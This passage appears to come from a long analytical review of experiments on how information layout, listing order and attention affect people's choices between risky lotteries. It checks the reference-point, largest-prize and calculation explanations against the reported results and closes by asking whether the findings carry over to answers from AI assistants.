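The explanation could work for one group, the participants who used the smaller of the two top prizes. Their median loss aversion was only 0.50, meaning that they weighted gains twice as heavily as losses. With that value in place of 2.25, the riskier option becomes more attractive once the reference point passes about 3.6 points, so a modest rise would encourage risk. But this group was a small minority, and the estimates for more than three quarters of all participants indicated loss aversion.

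These results come from choices in which participants saw all the information at once, as coloured bars with the payoffs in increasing order. They show where reference points tend to be under ordinary conditions. A characteristic-based display might still move them, but it would have to move them a long way, past every value these rules produce.

### The same calculation with losses

The table of reference points also applies to the first experiment, because the formulas use only the distance between an outcome and the reference point. A reference point of zero in the mixed choices is equivalent to one of 2 in the gains-only choices. At that reference point, the safer option leads 4.57 to 2.99.

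According to Mittone and Papi, the alternative-based group had a higher reference point than the characteristic-based group in this experiment. Suppose it was 6 points, the expected value, while the characteristic-based group's stayed at zero. The safer option's lead would then be 3.48 in the alternative-based group and 1.58 in the characteristic-based group. The alternative-based group should therefore have chosen more safely, but it took more risk. For the reference point alone to explain this, that group's reference point would have to be above about 10.5 points, well over the safer lottery's gain of 7.60.

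Another way of using the reference point fits the results better. Under five of the six rules, adding 2 points to every outcome also raises the reference point by 2 points, so people's choices should not change. This matches the alternative-based group and the group that saw everything, whose choices barely changed. Only people who keep zero as their reference point should be affected. For them, adding the points removes the losses and shrinks the safer option's lead from 1.58 to 0.43. With decision weights, a lead of 0.48 becomes a deficit of 0.30. Either way, they should take more risk without losses, as the characteristic-based group did.

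Perhaps the characteristic-based display kept people's reference point at zero, while the other displays let it move with the outcomes. This is almost the reverse of the original proposal. It is somewhat plausible because, in the mixed choices, one click showed only gains and the other only losses, which made the minus signs easy to notice.

But this version doesn't fit well either. If the alternative-based group counted from the largest amount it could be sure of, the safer option's lead in that group would be 1.44 in both experiments. The characteristic-based group should then have taken much more risk than the alternative-based group with gains only, and slightly less with losses, but the observed gaps were equally large. People would also have to feel a deduction from their 10-point fee as a real loss, and most participants in Harrison and Swarthout's experiments did not treat money they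 had just received that way. This version, too, was made to fit results that were already known.

### What participants opened and what they reported

Mittone and Papi support their account with records of what people in the characteristic-based group opened. In the mixed choices, people who opened both the gains and the losses were 8.6 percentage points more likely to choose the riskier lottery than people who opened only one (p about 0.10). In the gains-only choices, people who opened both prizes were about 18 percentage points less likely to choose the riskier lottery (p about 0.01). In both experiments, people who had seen everything chose more like the other groups.

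This suggests that seeing outcomes separately matters, but it doesn't specifically support the reference-point view. Participants decided what to open, so those who opened both may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they chose.

Missing information could also produce the pattern, without any change in the reference point. Someone who skips the losses presumably knows, after a problem or two, that both lotteries can lose money, but not how much. Looking reveals that the loss is never more than 1.48 points, which makes the riskier lottery easier to accept. In the gains-only choices, looking at the low prizes reveals that the riskier lottery's is at most 0.75 points and the safer one's is at least 1.40, which makes the riskier lottery less attractive.

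However, skipping can't fully explain the layout effect. In the mixed choices, even if everyone in the characteristic-based group had left something unopened in every problem, the difference of 8.6 percentage points would only just match the 9-point gap between the displays, and most people probably skipped much less. Skipping could explain more of the gap in the gains-only choices, where leaving something unopened in half of the problems would be enough to account for it.

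Other click data from the mixed choices are evidence against this view. If attention to the high outcomes shapes the reference point, people who opened the gains more often should have chosen differently from people who opened them less often. Mittone and Papi were surprised to find no such relationship. More time spent on the gains went with riskier choices, but so did more time spent on the losses.

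Participants were also asked what had mattered most to them. In both experiments, the characteristic-based group most often answered "the probabilities", while the other two groups most often answered "both the outcomes and the probabilities". According to the reference-point account, people with the characteristic-based display focus on the high prize and give relatively little attention to its probability, so one would expect them to name the outcomes.

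Mittone and Papi reply, reasonably, that people are poor at reporting their own reasoning afterwards and that the answers don't rule out their interpretation. Also, because of a software error, only 114 of the 181 people in the first experiment were asked the question. Still, the answers fit the choices in that experiment rather well. The safer lottery always had the better chance of a gain (60% to 80%, against 20% to 40%), so anyone who went mainly by the probabilities would have chosen it. But this was equally true in the gains-only experiment, where people gave the same answer and took more risk.

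A more direct test would be to repeat Baillon and colleagues' procedure with each layout and see whether the estimated reference points differ. Mittone and Papi suggest an experiment in which every outcome is a loss, but nobody appears to have published one. It would be a demanding test of their account because, with a reference point of zero, all the outcomes would already count as losses, and raising it would slightly weaken the preference for the riskier option. If a characteristic-based layout still made people take much more risk, a higher reference point could not be the reason.

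## The view that the layout changes whether people combine prizes with probabilities

Liu and colleagues open their paper with an investment counsellor who has two plans to offer. One earns $1,000 with a probability of 90%, and the other earns $1,500 with a probability of 70%. The counsellor can describe each plan in turn, or give both amounts and then both probabilities. Liu and colleagues attribute the effect of layout to how people calculate.

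On this view, describing one plan at a time makes it easy to multiply each prize by its probability, so people tend to choose the plan with the higher expected value. Listing all the amounts and then all the probabilities makes it easy to compare the plans on each characteristic separately, so people tend to take a shortcut and decide based on only one. The layout may therefore change how much risk people take, but only because it changes how they evaluate the plans.

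Whether people calculate expected values is only loosely linked to how much risk they take, as the counsellor's plans show. The $1,000 plan has an expected value of $900 and the $1,500 plan has one of $1,050, so someone who calculates takes the $1,500 plan, and so does someone who looks only at the larger prize. Someone using the priority heuristic takes the $1,000 plan, because both plans can pay nothing and that one is less likely to. Liu and colleagues name both the largest-prize rule and the priority heuristic as examples of the shortcuts they mean. If hearing the amounts first leads a client to use one of these shortcuts instead of calculating, the client might therefore take the same risk or less, but not more.

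### The same sixty choices in two layouts

Liu and colleagues tested the idea with students, on screens and with much smaller sums. Each option paid a single prize of 1 to 99 yuan with a stated probability, and otherwise nothing. In the alternative-based task, one key showed the prize and probability of option A, and another showed those of option B. In the characteristic-based task, one key showed both probabilities and the other showed both prizes. Students could look for as long as they liked before moving to a separate screen to choose.

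Every student did both tasks with the same 60 pairs of options, at least three days apart. Afterwards the experimenters picked one choice at random and paid a tenth of what it won. The second experiment added an eye tracker and used new pairs in which the option with the larger prize always had the lower expected value.

| | First experiment | Eye-tracking experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 45 | 50 |
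| Pairs in which a student chose the same option both times | 78% | 82% |
| Odds ratio for choosing the higher expected value (alternative-based against characteristic-based) | 1.32 | 2.08 |
| Average viewing time, alternative-based | 4.88 seconds | 4.32 seconds |
| Average viewing time, characteristic-based | 4.13 seconds | 3.86 seconds |

The odds ratio of 2.08 means that the odds of choosing the option with the higher expected value were about twice as high with the alternative-based layout. The share of such choices was only about 7 percentage points higher.

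In the eye-tracking experiment, choosing against expected value always meant choosing a larger and less likely prize, so the characteristic-based layout made students take more risk. Most people would call these options riskier, although they are not riskier in the strict sense used for lotteries with equal expected values. Students chose differently in the two tasks in 18% of the pairs. The net shift of 7 points implies that they took the larger prize only with the characteristic-based layout in about 12.5% of pairs, and only with the alternative-based one in about 5.5%. Some of this switching occurred because people answer inconsistently when they face the same question twice.

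The choice of pairs also makes the result ambiguous. The option with the larger prize had the lower expected value in all 60 pairs, so a layout that only caused more mistakes would have looked like one that drew students to large prizes.

The pairs in the first experiment were random, so the larger prize probably had the higher expected value in about half of them. An attraction to large prizes would increase expected-value choices in those pairs and reduce them in the others, whereas mistakes would reduce them in both. The experiment's smaller odds ratio of 1.32 therefore hints at an attraction to large prizes, although the pairs may also have differed in difficulty. Liu and colleagues have put their data online, so anyone could check this by analysing the two kinds of pair separately.

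Most students seem to have combined prizes with probabilities whatever the layout. In the eye-tracking experiment, expected value described choices better than the largest-prize rule did for 98% of students with the alternative-based layout and 88% with the characteristic-based one, a difference of five people. If those five had switched rules completely, they could account for the entire 7-point effect. The comparison included only these two rules, so a student who combined prizes with distorted probabilities, as in prospect theory, would have counted as following whichever rule fit their choices better.

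The viewing times support the same conclusion. Students took less time when the expected values were further apart, but the difference between the prizes had no detectable effect on viewing time. People who compared only the prizes should have shown the opposite pattern.

### What the eye movements add

To measure the direction of search, Liu and colleagues counted eye movements between the prize and the probability of one option ($r_a$) and eye movements between the same characteristic of different options ($r_d$). For two options with two characteristics, their index reduces to

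$$SM = \sqrt{2}\,\frac{r_a - r_d}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where N is the total number of eye movements. Someone who makes three movements within options and one across them scores 1.41. The average was 1.87 with the alternative-based layout and −0.98 with the characteristic-based one, so the layout clearly changed how students searched.

Liu and colleagues then used a mediation analysis, which divides an effect into the part that runs through an intermediate step and the remainder. The layout's total effect on the probability of choosing the option with the higher expected value was 0.07. The part that ran through the search index was 0.12, and the remainder was −0.06 (the parts don't sum exactly to the total because of rounding). They conclude that the layout changed choices by changing the direction of search.

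It is hard to put much weight on this analysis. When the screen showed only one option, students could look only within that option until they pressed a key, so the layout largely determined the index. Few students can have searched the same way in both tasks, which leaves little data for estimating the layout's effect with search held constant. The 0.12 also depends on differences between choices made with the same layout. Students who looked back and forth between a prize and its probability chose the higher expected value more often, but they may have done so because they already meant to calculate.

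Memory could also explain the result. With the characteristic-based layout, students had to remember two prizes while looking at two probabilities, which makes it harder to multiply prizes by probabilities, even for someone who wants to. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no condition displayed everything on the screen at once. Their experiments therefore can't show whether one layout improved on ordinary reading or the other made it worse.

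Nor does comparing like with like have to mean giving up on combining. For options with a single prize,

$$p_A x_A > p_B x_B \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \frac{p_A}{p_B} > \frac{x_B}{x_A}.$$

A client who hears the amounts first can notice that $1,500 is 1.5 times $1,000, while 90% is only about 1.3 times 70%. This comparison across plans is enough to show that the $1,500 plan has the higher expected value. It no longer works when an option has two or more prizes, because the client then has to multiply each prize by its probability and add the results.

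### Two meanings of "characteristic"

Liu and colleagues treated all the prizes as one characteristic and all the probabilities as another. Mittone and Papi kept each prize next to its probability. The two teams therefore tested much the same alternative-based layout but different characteristic-based layouts.

For the counsellor's plans, Mittone and Papi's display would show $1,000 (90%) next to $1,500 (70%) after a single click, which gives users all the information about both plans. Their layout causes difficulty only when a lottery has several prizes. Even then, users can multiply each prize by its probability as before, but the layout makes it harder to add up the results.

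Mittone and Papi's lotteries also all had the same expected value within an experiment, so nobody could choose one with a higher expected value. The view that layout affects calculation therefore doesn't predict their results unless we specify which shortcut people use instead of calculating. That shortcut would have to lead people to take more risk with gains and less risk with small losses.

Aimone, Ball and King-Casas (2016), in *‘Nudging’ Risky Decision-Making*, used a display closer to the one that separates prizes from probabilities, although all their participants saw the complete lotteries just before choosing. Zhang, Aimone, Ball and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of task difficulty and presentation format on eye movements*, write that in the 2016 study, people who received the information lottery by lottery chose the higher-paying and riskier lotteries.

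Liu and colleagues found the opposite in their eye-tracking experiment. The two results could be compatible if the riskier lotteries had the higher expected values, as in the counsellor's example. But the summary is unreliable, because it attributes the same finding to Mittone and Papi (2020), who found the reverse.

### When everything is visible

Teal, Kusev and colleagues (2024), in *Participants' Utilitarian Choice Is Influenced by Gamble Presentation and Age*, report a result that seems hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' work. They asked 278 people, with an average age of 53, to make one hypothetical choice between a 55% chance of £0.50 (option A) and a 15% chance of £1.50 (option B). No information was hidden. Some people saw the options side by side, and others saw one above the other.

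The odds of choosing option B were about a third as high when the options were stacked (odds ratio 0.34, 95% CI 0.15 to 0.80). Option A has the higher expected value, at 27.5 pence compared with 22.5 pence for option B. Teal and colleagues think stacking made the probabilities easier to compare, and that comparison favors option A.

If so, easier comparison across options led to more choices of the higher expected value. In the eye-tracking experiment, the likelier prize also always had the higher expected value, but a layout that favoured comparison led people to choose it less often. Stacking should also have made the prizes easier to compare, though, and option B's prize is three times as large. Teal and colleagues don't explain why the probabilities mattered more, and one pair of options isn't enough to establish the reason.

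Eye movements suggest another interpretation. Zhang and colleagues tracked the eyes of 50 people who each made 100 choices between two lotteries. Each lottery had either its own row, much like the stacked options, or its own column. With rows, 52.3% of eye movements were between the prize and the probability of the same lottery, compared with 47.1% with columns. Stacking may therefore have helped people to read each option as a whole, as Liu and colleagues would recommend.

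The choices partly fit this view. If the layout affects calculation, it should matter most when calculation is hard. When the numbers were awkward, such as $3.70 with a probability of 89%, people chose the option with the higher expected value 4.5 percentage points less often with columns than with rows. The layout made no significant difference when the numbers were easy, such as $3 with a probability of 90%.

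However, the difference in eye movements came almost entirely from the first movement in each trial, which usually went from left to right, as in reading English. Without that movement, the shares were 49.7% and 49.5%. One glance is unlikely to explain the whole difference in choices.

Zhang and colleagues also found no significant effect of the arrangement on how often people took the riskier lottery. That lottery had the higher expected value in 64 of the 100 pairs and the lower in the other 36, so worse calculation did not consistently push people towards risk. This is some of the better evidence that a layout can affect how well people calculate without making them generally bolder or more cautious.

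All of these studies treat choosing the higher expected value as a sign that people combined prizes with probabilities. But prospect theory also combines them, and it can favor the option with the lower expected value. Under its 1992 formulas, a 55% chance counts as about 45% and a 15% chance as about 23%. The formulas give option B a value of 0.32 and option A a value of 0.24. Someone who chose option B may therefore have carefully combined the prizes with weights that differ from the stated probabilities.

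### Layout and decoys in choices without risk

Research on consumer choice offers a wider test, since products have characteristics but usually no stated probabilities. Layout clearly influences how people search for product information. *A new task format for investigating information search and organization* describes an experiment by Bettman and Kakkar in which people mostly searched the way the information was organised, whether by brand or by characteristic.

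It is less clear whether this changes what people choose. Much of the evidence concerns decoys, extra options that shift people's preferences between the others. Suppose one apartment scores 7.4 for size and 5.7 for location, and another scores 5.9 and 7.2. A third apartment with 6.3 and 5.0 is worse than the first on both counts but larger than the second. Few people have a reason to choose the third apartment, but adding it tends to make the first more popular, which psychologists call the attraction effect.

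Researchers also study the compromise effect, in which an extreme third option makes the middle option more popular, and the similarity effect, in which a third option takes choices away from the one it resembles. *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour* reports that decoys also sway choices among three lotteries, and that compromise decoys have a weaker effect than inferior ones.

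People can notice that a decoy is inferior only if they compare it with another option, so a layout that makes comparison easier should strengthen the attraction effect. Cataldo and Cohen found this in 2019 with bar charts comparing apartments. The attraction effect appeared when the chart grouped the bars by characteristic and disappeared when it grouped them by apartment. Grouping by apartment also reversed the compromise effect, and grouping by characteristic reversed the similarity effect.

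A much larger experiment did not reproduce the result for the attraction effect. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, recruited 2,293 people online, about 2,000 of whom chose among three versions of products such as laptops and paper towels. The favoured option received 60.2% of the choices that went to either it or its main competitor with the alternative-based layout, and 60.3% with the characteristic-based layout. A separate analysis of the bar charts alone also found no effect of layout.

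Listing order mattered much more than layout. The favoured option's share was 66.1% when the decoy came first, the favoured option second and the competitor last. It fell to 56.1% when the favoured option came first and the competitor stood between it and the decoy. Numbers also produced a stronger attraction effect than bar charts (62.3% against 58.2%). The layout did slightly change how much the listing order mattered.

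Hasan and colleagues suggest that the number of choices may explain the conflicting results. Their participants made 12 choices each, while those in the earlier experiment made many more and may have adopted shortcuts that depend on which comparisons are easy. If that is right, a layout effect measured over dozens of choices could overstate the effect on a single decision. But Teal and colleagues found a large effect with only one choice, so the effect doesn't always require repetition.

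Layout is also only one influence on what people compare. *Attribute commensurability and context effects in preferential choice* (Hayes, Holmes and Trueblood, 2024) reports two experiments with 954 adults in total. The attraction and compromise effects were strong when laptops were described by processor speed in gigahertz and memory size in gigabytes, but mostly disappeared when both characteristics were rated on the same scale. The researchers argue that a common scale lets people compare one laptop's processor with another's memory, and that these comparisons cancel out the advantage the decoy creates. Prizes and probabilities have different units, so people are less likely to compare one lottery's prize with another's probability.

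Given the consumer studies, we can't safely assume that a layout that changes how people read will also change what they choose. These studies are also closer to ordinary reading than the button experiments, because Hasan and colleagues kept every number or bar in view and in effect only swapped the table's rows and columns. In the button experiments, some of the effect may come from people having to remember hidden numbers.

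## What decides whether choices become riskier or safer

All three explanations assume that a layout changes what people look at, and that this changes what they choose. Click records and eye trackers directly show the change in what people look at. The effect on choices is harder to establish, because people also look longer at things they already want. If that is the only reason attention and choice are linked, drawing someone's attention to a large prize won't make them more likely to gamble.

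The explanations also lead to different predictions about listing order. If people take more risk because the largest prizes come first, putting the smallest prizes first should make them more cautious. If the layout mainly makes it harder to combine prizes with probabilities, the order of the prizes should matter much less.

### Attention that accompanies a choice

Stewart, Hermens and Matthews (2015), in *Eye Movements in Risky Choice*, tracked the eyes of 48 people as they chose between a likely smaller prize and a less likely larger one. People tended to choose the gamble they had looked at more often, mostly independently of the prizes and probabilities. Because nobody controlled where participants looked, Stewart and colleagues make no claim about whether looking influenced choice or choice influenced looking.

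People's risk-taking is also linked to which individual numbers they look at. In *The formation of preference in risky choice*, Glickman, Sharoni and colleagues (2019) drew prizes as bars and probabilities as pie charts to discourage arithmetic. When two options had similar expected values, people who looked more often at the higher prize chose the riskier option more often (a correlation of 0.58). Those who looked more often at the higher probability chose it less often (a correlation of −0.45).

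The largest-prize view would predict this, but a person's taste for risk may affect where they look, since people who enjoy risk have good reason to study the large prize. Lee, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023), in *Risky decisions are influenced by individual attributes*, found that risk-averse people seemed to focus on the probability unless the prize was especially high, while other people seemed to focus on the prize unless its probability was especially low.

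The task can also change attention and preference together. In *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, Kim, Seligman and Kable (2012) asked 24 people to choose between gambles, such as an 84% chance of $20 and a 24% chance of $70, and to put a price on each one. People usually chose the gamble with the likelier prize but put a higher price on the one with the larger prize. They looked more at probabilities while choosing and more at prizes while pricing. The change in attention could have caused the change in preference, or the task could have caused both.

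There is also some evidence that people keep looking at an option after they have settled on it. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* reanalyzes several food-choice experiments. If looking at a food makes it seem better, people who choose the food they had rated lower should have looked at it for longer. The data departed systematically from this prediction and a related one. These choices involved no stated risks, but the results are a reason not to treat every correlation between gaze and choice as an effect of gaze.

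### Experiments that direct attention

Researchers have to control attention to find out whether it affects choices. Pachur, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues (2018) did this in *Prospect Theory Reflects Selective Allocation of Attention*, after measuring how attention relates to prospect theory's parameters.

In the first experiment, 90 people each made 91 choices, then made the same choices again about three weeks later. Boxes hid the numbers and opened when the cursor passed over them. People who spent more time on losses than on gains were somewhat more loss averse in their choices (a correlation of 0.31). People who spent more time on probabilities responded to them more accurately (0.26). On average, participants looked at losses 9% longer than at gains, but their choices showed almost no loss aversion.

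In the second experiment, Pachur and colleagues controlled how long each number stayed visible after a participant opened its box. For 40 participants, losses stayed visible for 900 milliseconds and all other numbers for 300. For another 41, gains stayed visible longer, and for the remaining 39, every box closed after 300 milliseconds. All participants could reopen the boxes as often as they liked.

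| | Losses visible longer | Equal times | Gains visible longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on losses divided by time on gains | 2.82 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Choices of the option that loss aversion makes less attractive | 53.2% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Estimated loss aversion, outer groups only | 1.08 | | 0.92 |

Choices moved in the expected direction, but the trend across the three groups was barely statistically significant. An eightfold difference in relative viewing time changed only 5% of choices, an effect that Pachur and colleagues acknowledge "might be considered rather small".

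Relative attention to losses also predicts the opposite of Mittone and Papi's result with small losses. In that experiment, the characteristic-based group opened losses 0.62 times as often as gains. With the alternative-based display, each click showed both, so the ratio was 1. Paying relatively less attention to losses should have made the characteristic-based group slightly less loss averse and so more willing to take risks, but it took less risk. Openings are a rougher measure of attention than viewing time, but something other than the extra attention to gains must have made this group cautious.

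For lotteries with only gains, differences in attention fit the direction of the shift in risk-taking but not its size. The characteristic-based group opened the high prizes about one and a half times as often as the low ones, and took the riskier option 9 percentage points more often than the alternative-based group. That shift is nearly twice the one Pachur and colleagues produced with a much stronger manipulation, though the comparison is rough because the lotteries were different. I still expect the numbers people see side by side to matter more than how long they look at each one.

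Hirmas and Engelmann, in *Impulsiveness moderates the effects of exogenous attention on the sensitivity to gains* (2023), also controlled viewing times in a preregistered experiment. People saw a gamble's gain and loss in turn, one for 400 milliseconds and the other for 600 or 800, then accepted or rejected the gamble.

How long the gains or losses were visible did not change how often people accepted the gambles. A statistical model of their choices showed that they gave losses more weight when the losses were visible for 600 milliseconds, but not when they were visible for 800. When the gains were visible longer, people became more sensitive to both gains and losses. The differences in loss aversion were not significant. Longer exposure may therefore make people respond more strongly to the numbers in general, without making them consistently bolder or more cautious.

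Another technique lets people look freely but controls when they have to decide. In Wang and Liu (2021), *Can longer gaze duration determine risky investment decisions?*, a computer randomly picked one of two options as the target. It prompted the person to decide once they had looked at the target for at least 1.5 seconds and the other option for at least a quarter of a second, or after 3 seconds if they had not yet done so.

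The 42 participants chose the target 54.1% of the time when they waited for the question, but only 35.7% of the time when they answered early, as they were allowed to. The 54.1% exaggerates the effect because it excludes the early answers, when people often chose the other option. Over all trials, participants chose the target 51.1% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from chance (p = 0.05). The manipulation was also weak, since people looked longer at the target in only 55.3% of trials.

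Sui, Liu and Rao used this technique for risky choices in 2020. Wang and Liu cite their study as evidence that gaze can determine such choices, but also report that its participants spent less time looking at the target than at the other option. Longer looking therefore can't explain why participants chose the target.

Another problem is that people who already like the target look at it more, so they trigger the question sooner. In *The Power of Attention*, Ghaffari and Fiedler (2018) studied moral choices and choices that affected other people. Interrupting 116 participants in this way made them more likely to choose the target, but the researchers concluded that selection effects limited what they could infer. In their next study, they showed the options one after the other instead.

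Print size may affect choices more than viewing time does. Pachur and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment in which Weber and Kirsner printed either the highest or the lowest outcome of a gamble in larger, brighter type. People chose the riskier option 58% of the time when the highest outcome stood out and 51% when the lowest did. *How top-down and bottom-up attention modulate risky choice* reports that payoffs in larger print also had more influence when people chose between a sure amount and a random draw from eight numbers. An irrelevant distractor drew their gaze but did not change their choices.

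| What the researchers changed | Effect on choices |
|---|---|
| Whether the highest or lowest outcome stood out (Weber and Kirsner) | Riskier option: 58% against 51% |
| Whether gains or losses stayed visible longer (Pachur and colleagues) | Option less attractive to a loss-averse person: 58.2% against 53.2% |
| When people had to decide (Wang and Liu) | Target option: 51.1% against 50% by chance |
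| Whether the gain or the loss stayed visible longer (Hirmas and Engelmann) | No detectable change in how often people accepted |

Attention probably affects risky choices, but the effect in these experiments ranges from zero to about 7 percentage points. It is largest when the manipulation makes a relevant number more prominent, which a layout or listing order can also do.

### How people search when nothing steers them

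A layout can only redirect people who would otherwise have searched differently. In Zhang and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment, when the numbers were easy, 52.1% of eye movements went between the prize and probability of the same lottery, 37.1% went between the two lotteries' prizes or between their probabilities, and the rest were diagonal. With awkward numbers, the first two shares were 47.5% and 42.4%. Glickman and colleagues also found more movements within options than between them, even with bars and pie charts.

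People look both within and across options, but somewhat more within each one. An alternative-based layout, which groups information by option, is therefore closer to what they would do anyway, as Mittone and Papi suspected.

Search within options also lets people connect each prize with its own probability, a purpose that a simple count of eye movements doesn't reveal. In *Complex economic decisions from simple neurocognitive processes*, He and Bhatia (2023) describe two gambles. One offers a 99% chance of $100 and a 1% chance of $1, and the other swaps these probabilities. Both contain the same four numbers, so anyone who adds up impressions of prizes and probabilities separately can't tell them apart, even though the first is far better.

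He and Bhatia propose that people give likely prizes more influence by looking at them more often, without multiplying prizes by probabilities. After seeing a high probability, people are more likely to look at the prize that goes with it. To check that this was not just a result of the numbers being close together, they ran one experiment with prizes and probabilities next to each other and another with them on opposite sides of the screen. Combining these with earlier data, they found that most participants showed this habit and that people needed it to choose well.

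This gives the calculation view a more plausible mechanism than mental arithmetic. In Liu and colleagues' characteristic-based layout, someone who saw a high probability had to press a key to see the matching prize. Mittone and Papi's display showed the prize next to the probability, so it should have interfered with this habit much less.

But whether people search within or across options seems to be a better guide to how well they combine the numbers than to how much risk they generally take. Zhang and colleagues compared participants who looked more within lotteries with those who looked more across them. The first group chose the riskier lottery 1.6 percentage points less often, with a standard error of 6.1 points, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate difference in either direction. In Glickman and colleagues' experiment, people who looked more within options chose the option with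 the higher expected value more often (a correlation of 0.57).

Making the calculation harder has no consistent effect on risk-taking either. Zhang and colleagues' participants chose the riskier lottery about 4 percentage points more often when the numbers were awkward, but several earlier studies found that harder calculations made people less willing to take risks.

### What listing order does by itself

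An assistant that describes one option at a time still has to decide which comes first. Rigoli and Dolan (2018), in *Better than expected*, tested the effect of order with 41 adults. Each made 200 choices between a sure amount and a gamble with the same expected value, such as £3 for sure or a 50% chance of £6. One option appeared 1.5 seconds before the other, and both then stayed on the screen.

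The gamble's prize was £2 or £6 in low-value blocks of choices, and £6 or £10 in high-value blocks. Participants knew which kind of block they were in, so a £6 prize was better than expected in a low-value block and worse than expected in a high-value block.

Suppose a person expects the average value of the options in a block. In a low-value block, the options are worth £1 or £3, so the person expects £2. If the first option is worth £3, it exceeds that expectation by £1. The person then knows what the second option is worth, so it is no surprise. In a high-value block, the person expects £4, so a first option worth £3 falls short by £1. Rigoli and Dolan predicted that people would favour the first option in the low-value block and avoid it in the high-value block.

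| Share choosing the gamble when the prize was £6 | Gamble shown first | Sure amount shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Low-value block (better than expected) | 45% | 41% |
| High-value block (worse than expected) | 41% | 45% |

As predicted, showing the gamble first led people to take more risk when the offer was better than they expected and less when it was worse. The shift was only about 4 percentage points each way. Across all the choices, people picked the first option 50% of the time, so order had no overall effect.

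These results support the idea that expectations affect risky choices, but not the proposal that a layout raises the reference point. The expectations came from the blocks, which participants had practised for 200 trials. The order only determined which option the surprise favoured.

Order also interacts with framing. In a typical framing task, a person receives 10 euros and then chooses between a gamble and a sure option, which is worded as either keeping 4 euros or losing 6. People usually gamble more when the sure option is worded as a loss.

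Kwak and Huettel, in *The order of information processing alters economic gain-loss framing effects*, found that gain or loss wording changed people's choices more when the sure option was on the left. People tended to look left first, so they probably read the sure option, which carried the gain or loss wording, before the gamble. In a second experiment, the options appeared one after the other. Showing the sure option first also increased the framing effect, but only among people who generally took fewer risks.

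A larger framing effect means a wider gap in risk-taking between the gain and loss wordings. Putting the sure option first therefore made people more cautious when that option was described as a gain, bolder when it was described as a loss, or both. As in Rigoli and Dolan's experiment, the same order can make choices riskier or safer.

Kim and colleagues put the probabilities above the prizes for half of their participants and below them for the other half. The placement had no significant effect on people's choices or on the prices they gave, although they looked first at whichever was on top 77% of the time and looked at it about 28% longer overall. With only about 12 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Listing probabilities first could still make people more cautious, since the safer option usually has the better chance of winning.

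Stewart and colleagues also varied whether probabilities or prizes came first, and randomised which gamble came first. Neither order changed people's choices. In both experiments all the numbers stayed visible, as they would in a written answer.

Aimone and colleagues' experiment is a more direct test because it controlled the order in which people received the information. The summary by Zhang and colleagues misreports Mittone and Papi's result, but Aimone and Ball co-wrote it, so it is more credible about their own experiment. If the summary is right, an alternative-based presentation made people take more risk, the opposite of what Mittone and Papi found with gains.

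### What the explanations predict

The table below gives the expected effect of a characteristic-based layout compared with an alternative-based one. Except where noted, the options have equal expected values and the layout lists the best outcomes first. The entries for the reference-point view follow Mittone and Papi's proposal, with the implications of prospect theory's formulas in brackets where they differ.

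| Choice | Largest-prize view | Reference-point view | Calculation view | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains only | Riskier | Riskier (formulas: usually safer) | Depends on the shortcut | Riskier in two experiments, though weakly in the second |
| Mixed | Riskier | Safer (formulas: usually riskier) | Depends on the shortcut | Safer in one experiment |
| Losses only | Riskier | Little change, or slightly safer | Depends on the shortcut | Not tested |
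| Gains only, lowest prizes first | Safer, if people follow the first prizes they see | Safer, if the low prizes lower the reference point | Little different from highest prizes first | Not tested |
| Gains only, all probabilities before all prizes | Less risky than with prizes first | No clear prediction | Depends on the shortcut | Not tested directly; moving visible probabilities to the top had no detectable effect |

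(The results in the first two rows are those of Mittone and Papi. Liu and colleagues' experiments don't fit into the table, because their options had different expected values.)

None of the explanations predicted both of the tested rows in advance. The largest-prize view was wrong about mixed choices, and Mittone and Papi developed the reference-point view after seeing the results. The calculation view doesn't predict whether choices become riskier or safer until someone specifies the shortcut, which is the only reason it hasn't been wrong about the direction.

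Choices with only losses would be the most informative test. Subtracting 20 points from every outcome of the running example gives a safer option that loses 10.40 points with an 80% chance and 18.40 otherwise. The riskier option loses 0.78 points with a 40% chance and 19.48 otherwise. If people compare the best outcomes first, as the largest-prize view assumes, they should shift strongly towards the riskier option, because losing 0.78 points is much better than losing 10.40.

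Under prospect theory, the riskier option is worth slightly more here, whatever the layout. With the 1992 value function, the stated probabilities and a reference point of zero, the riskier option is worth about −19.14 and the safer one about −19.97. Raising the reference point by 2 points would only reduce the difference from 0.83 to 0.61.

Attention may affect losses differently from gains. *Attentional Over-Weighting in Gains, Attentional Under-Weighting in Losses* (Eum, Gonzalez and Rangel, 2023) reports that people give too much weight to an option they are looking at when its outcomes are gains, but too little when they are losses. If the same is true of individual outcomes, looking at a large loss could make it seem less serious. The largest-prize view would then need a separate explanation of how attention affects losses.

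Reversing the order of the prizes would mainly test the calculation view. Expected values are no harder to work out when 1.60 and 0.52 points are listed before 9.60 and 19.22, so if this order made people much more cautious, difficulty alone couldn't explain the change.

### Whether a general rule survives

Characteristic-based displays do not always make choices riskier. They did not when Mittone and Papi added small losses, and Aimone and colleagues may have found the opposite effect with a different display. What people see first does not always have the most influence either, since Rigoli and Dolan found that being first helped an option only when it was better than expected.

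A much narrower rule still fits the evidence. When every outcome is a gain and the highest prizes come first, people who uncover one prize at a time across all the options take more risk than people who uncover one whole option at a time. The evidence comes from two experiments by the same two researchers, who used participants from the same university and hid most of the numbers behind buttons. Despite these similarities, the gap in risk-taking was about half as large in the second experiment, so the size of the effect elsewhere is hard to predict.

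A larger experiment could show whether the rule depends on the sign of the outcomes, their order or both. It would need 12 groups, one for each combination of the two layouts, the two orders of outcomes and the three kinds of choice (gains only, mixed and losses only). If the results were as spread out as Mittone and Papi's later ones, each group would need roughly 95 people to give an 80% chance of detecting a 9-point gap between two layouts. The total would be a little over 1,100 people, about half as many as Hasan and colleagues recruited for their study of decoys.

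## Whether people who consult an AI assistant are affected in the same way

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies the layout of risky options in a written or spoken conversation with an AI assistant. For now, any conclusion has to rest on how closely an assistant's answers resemble the laboratory displays, and on experiments that changed other aspects of how a computer presents a choice.

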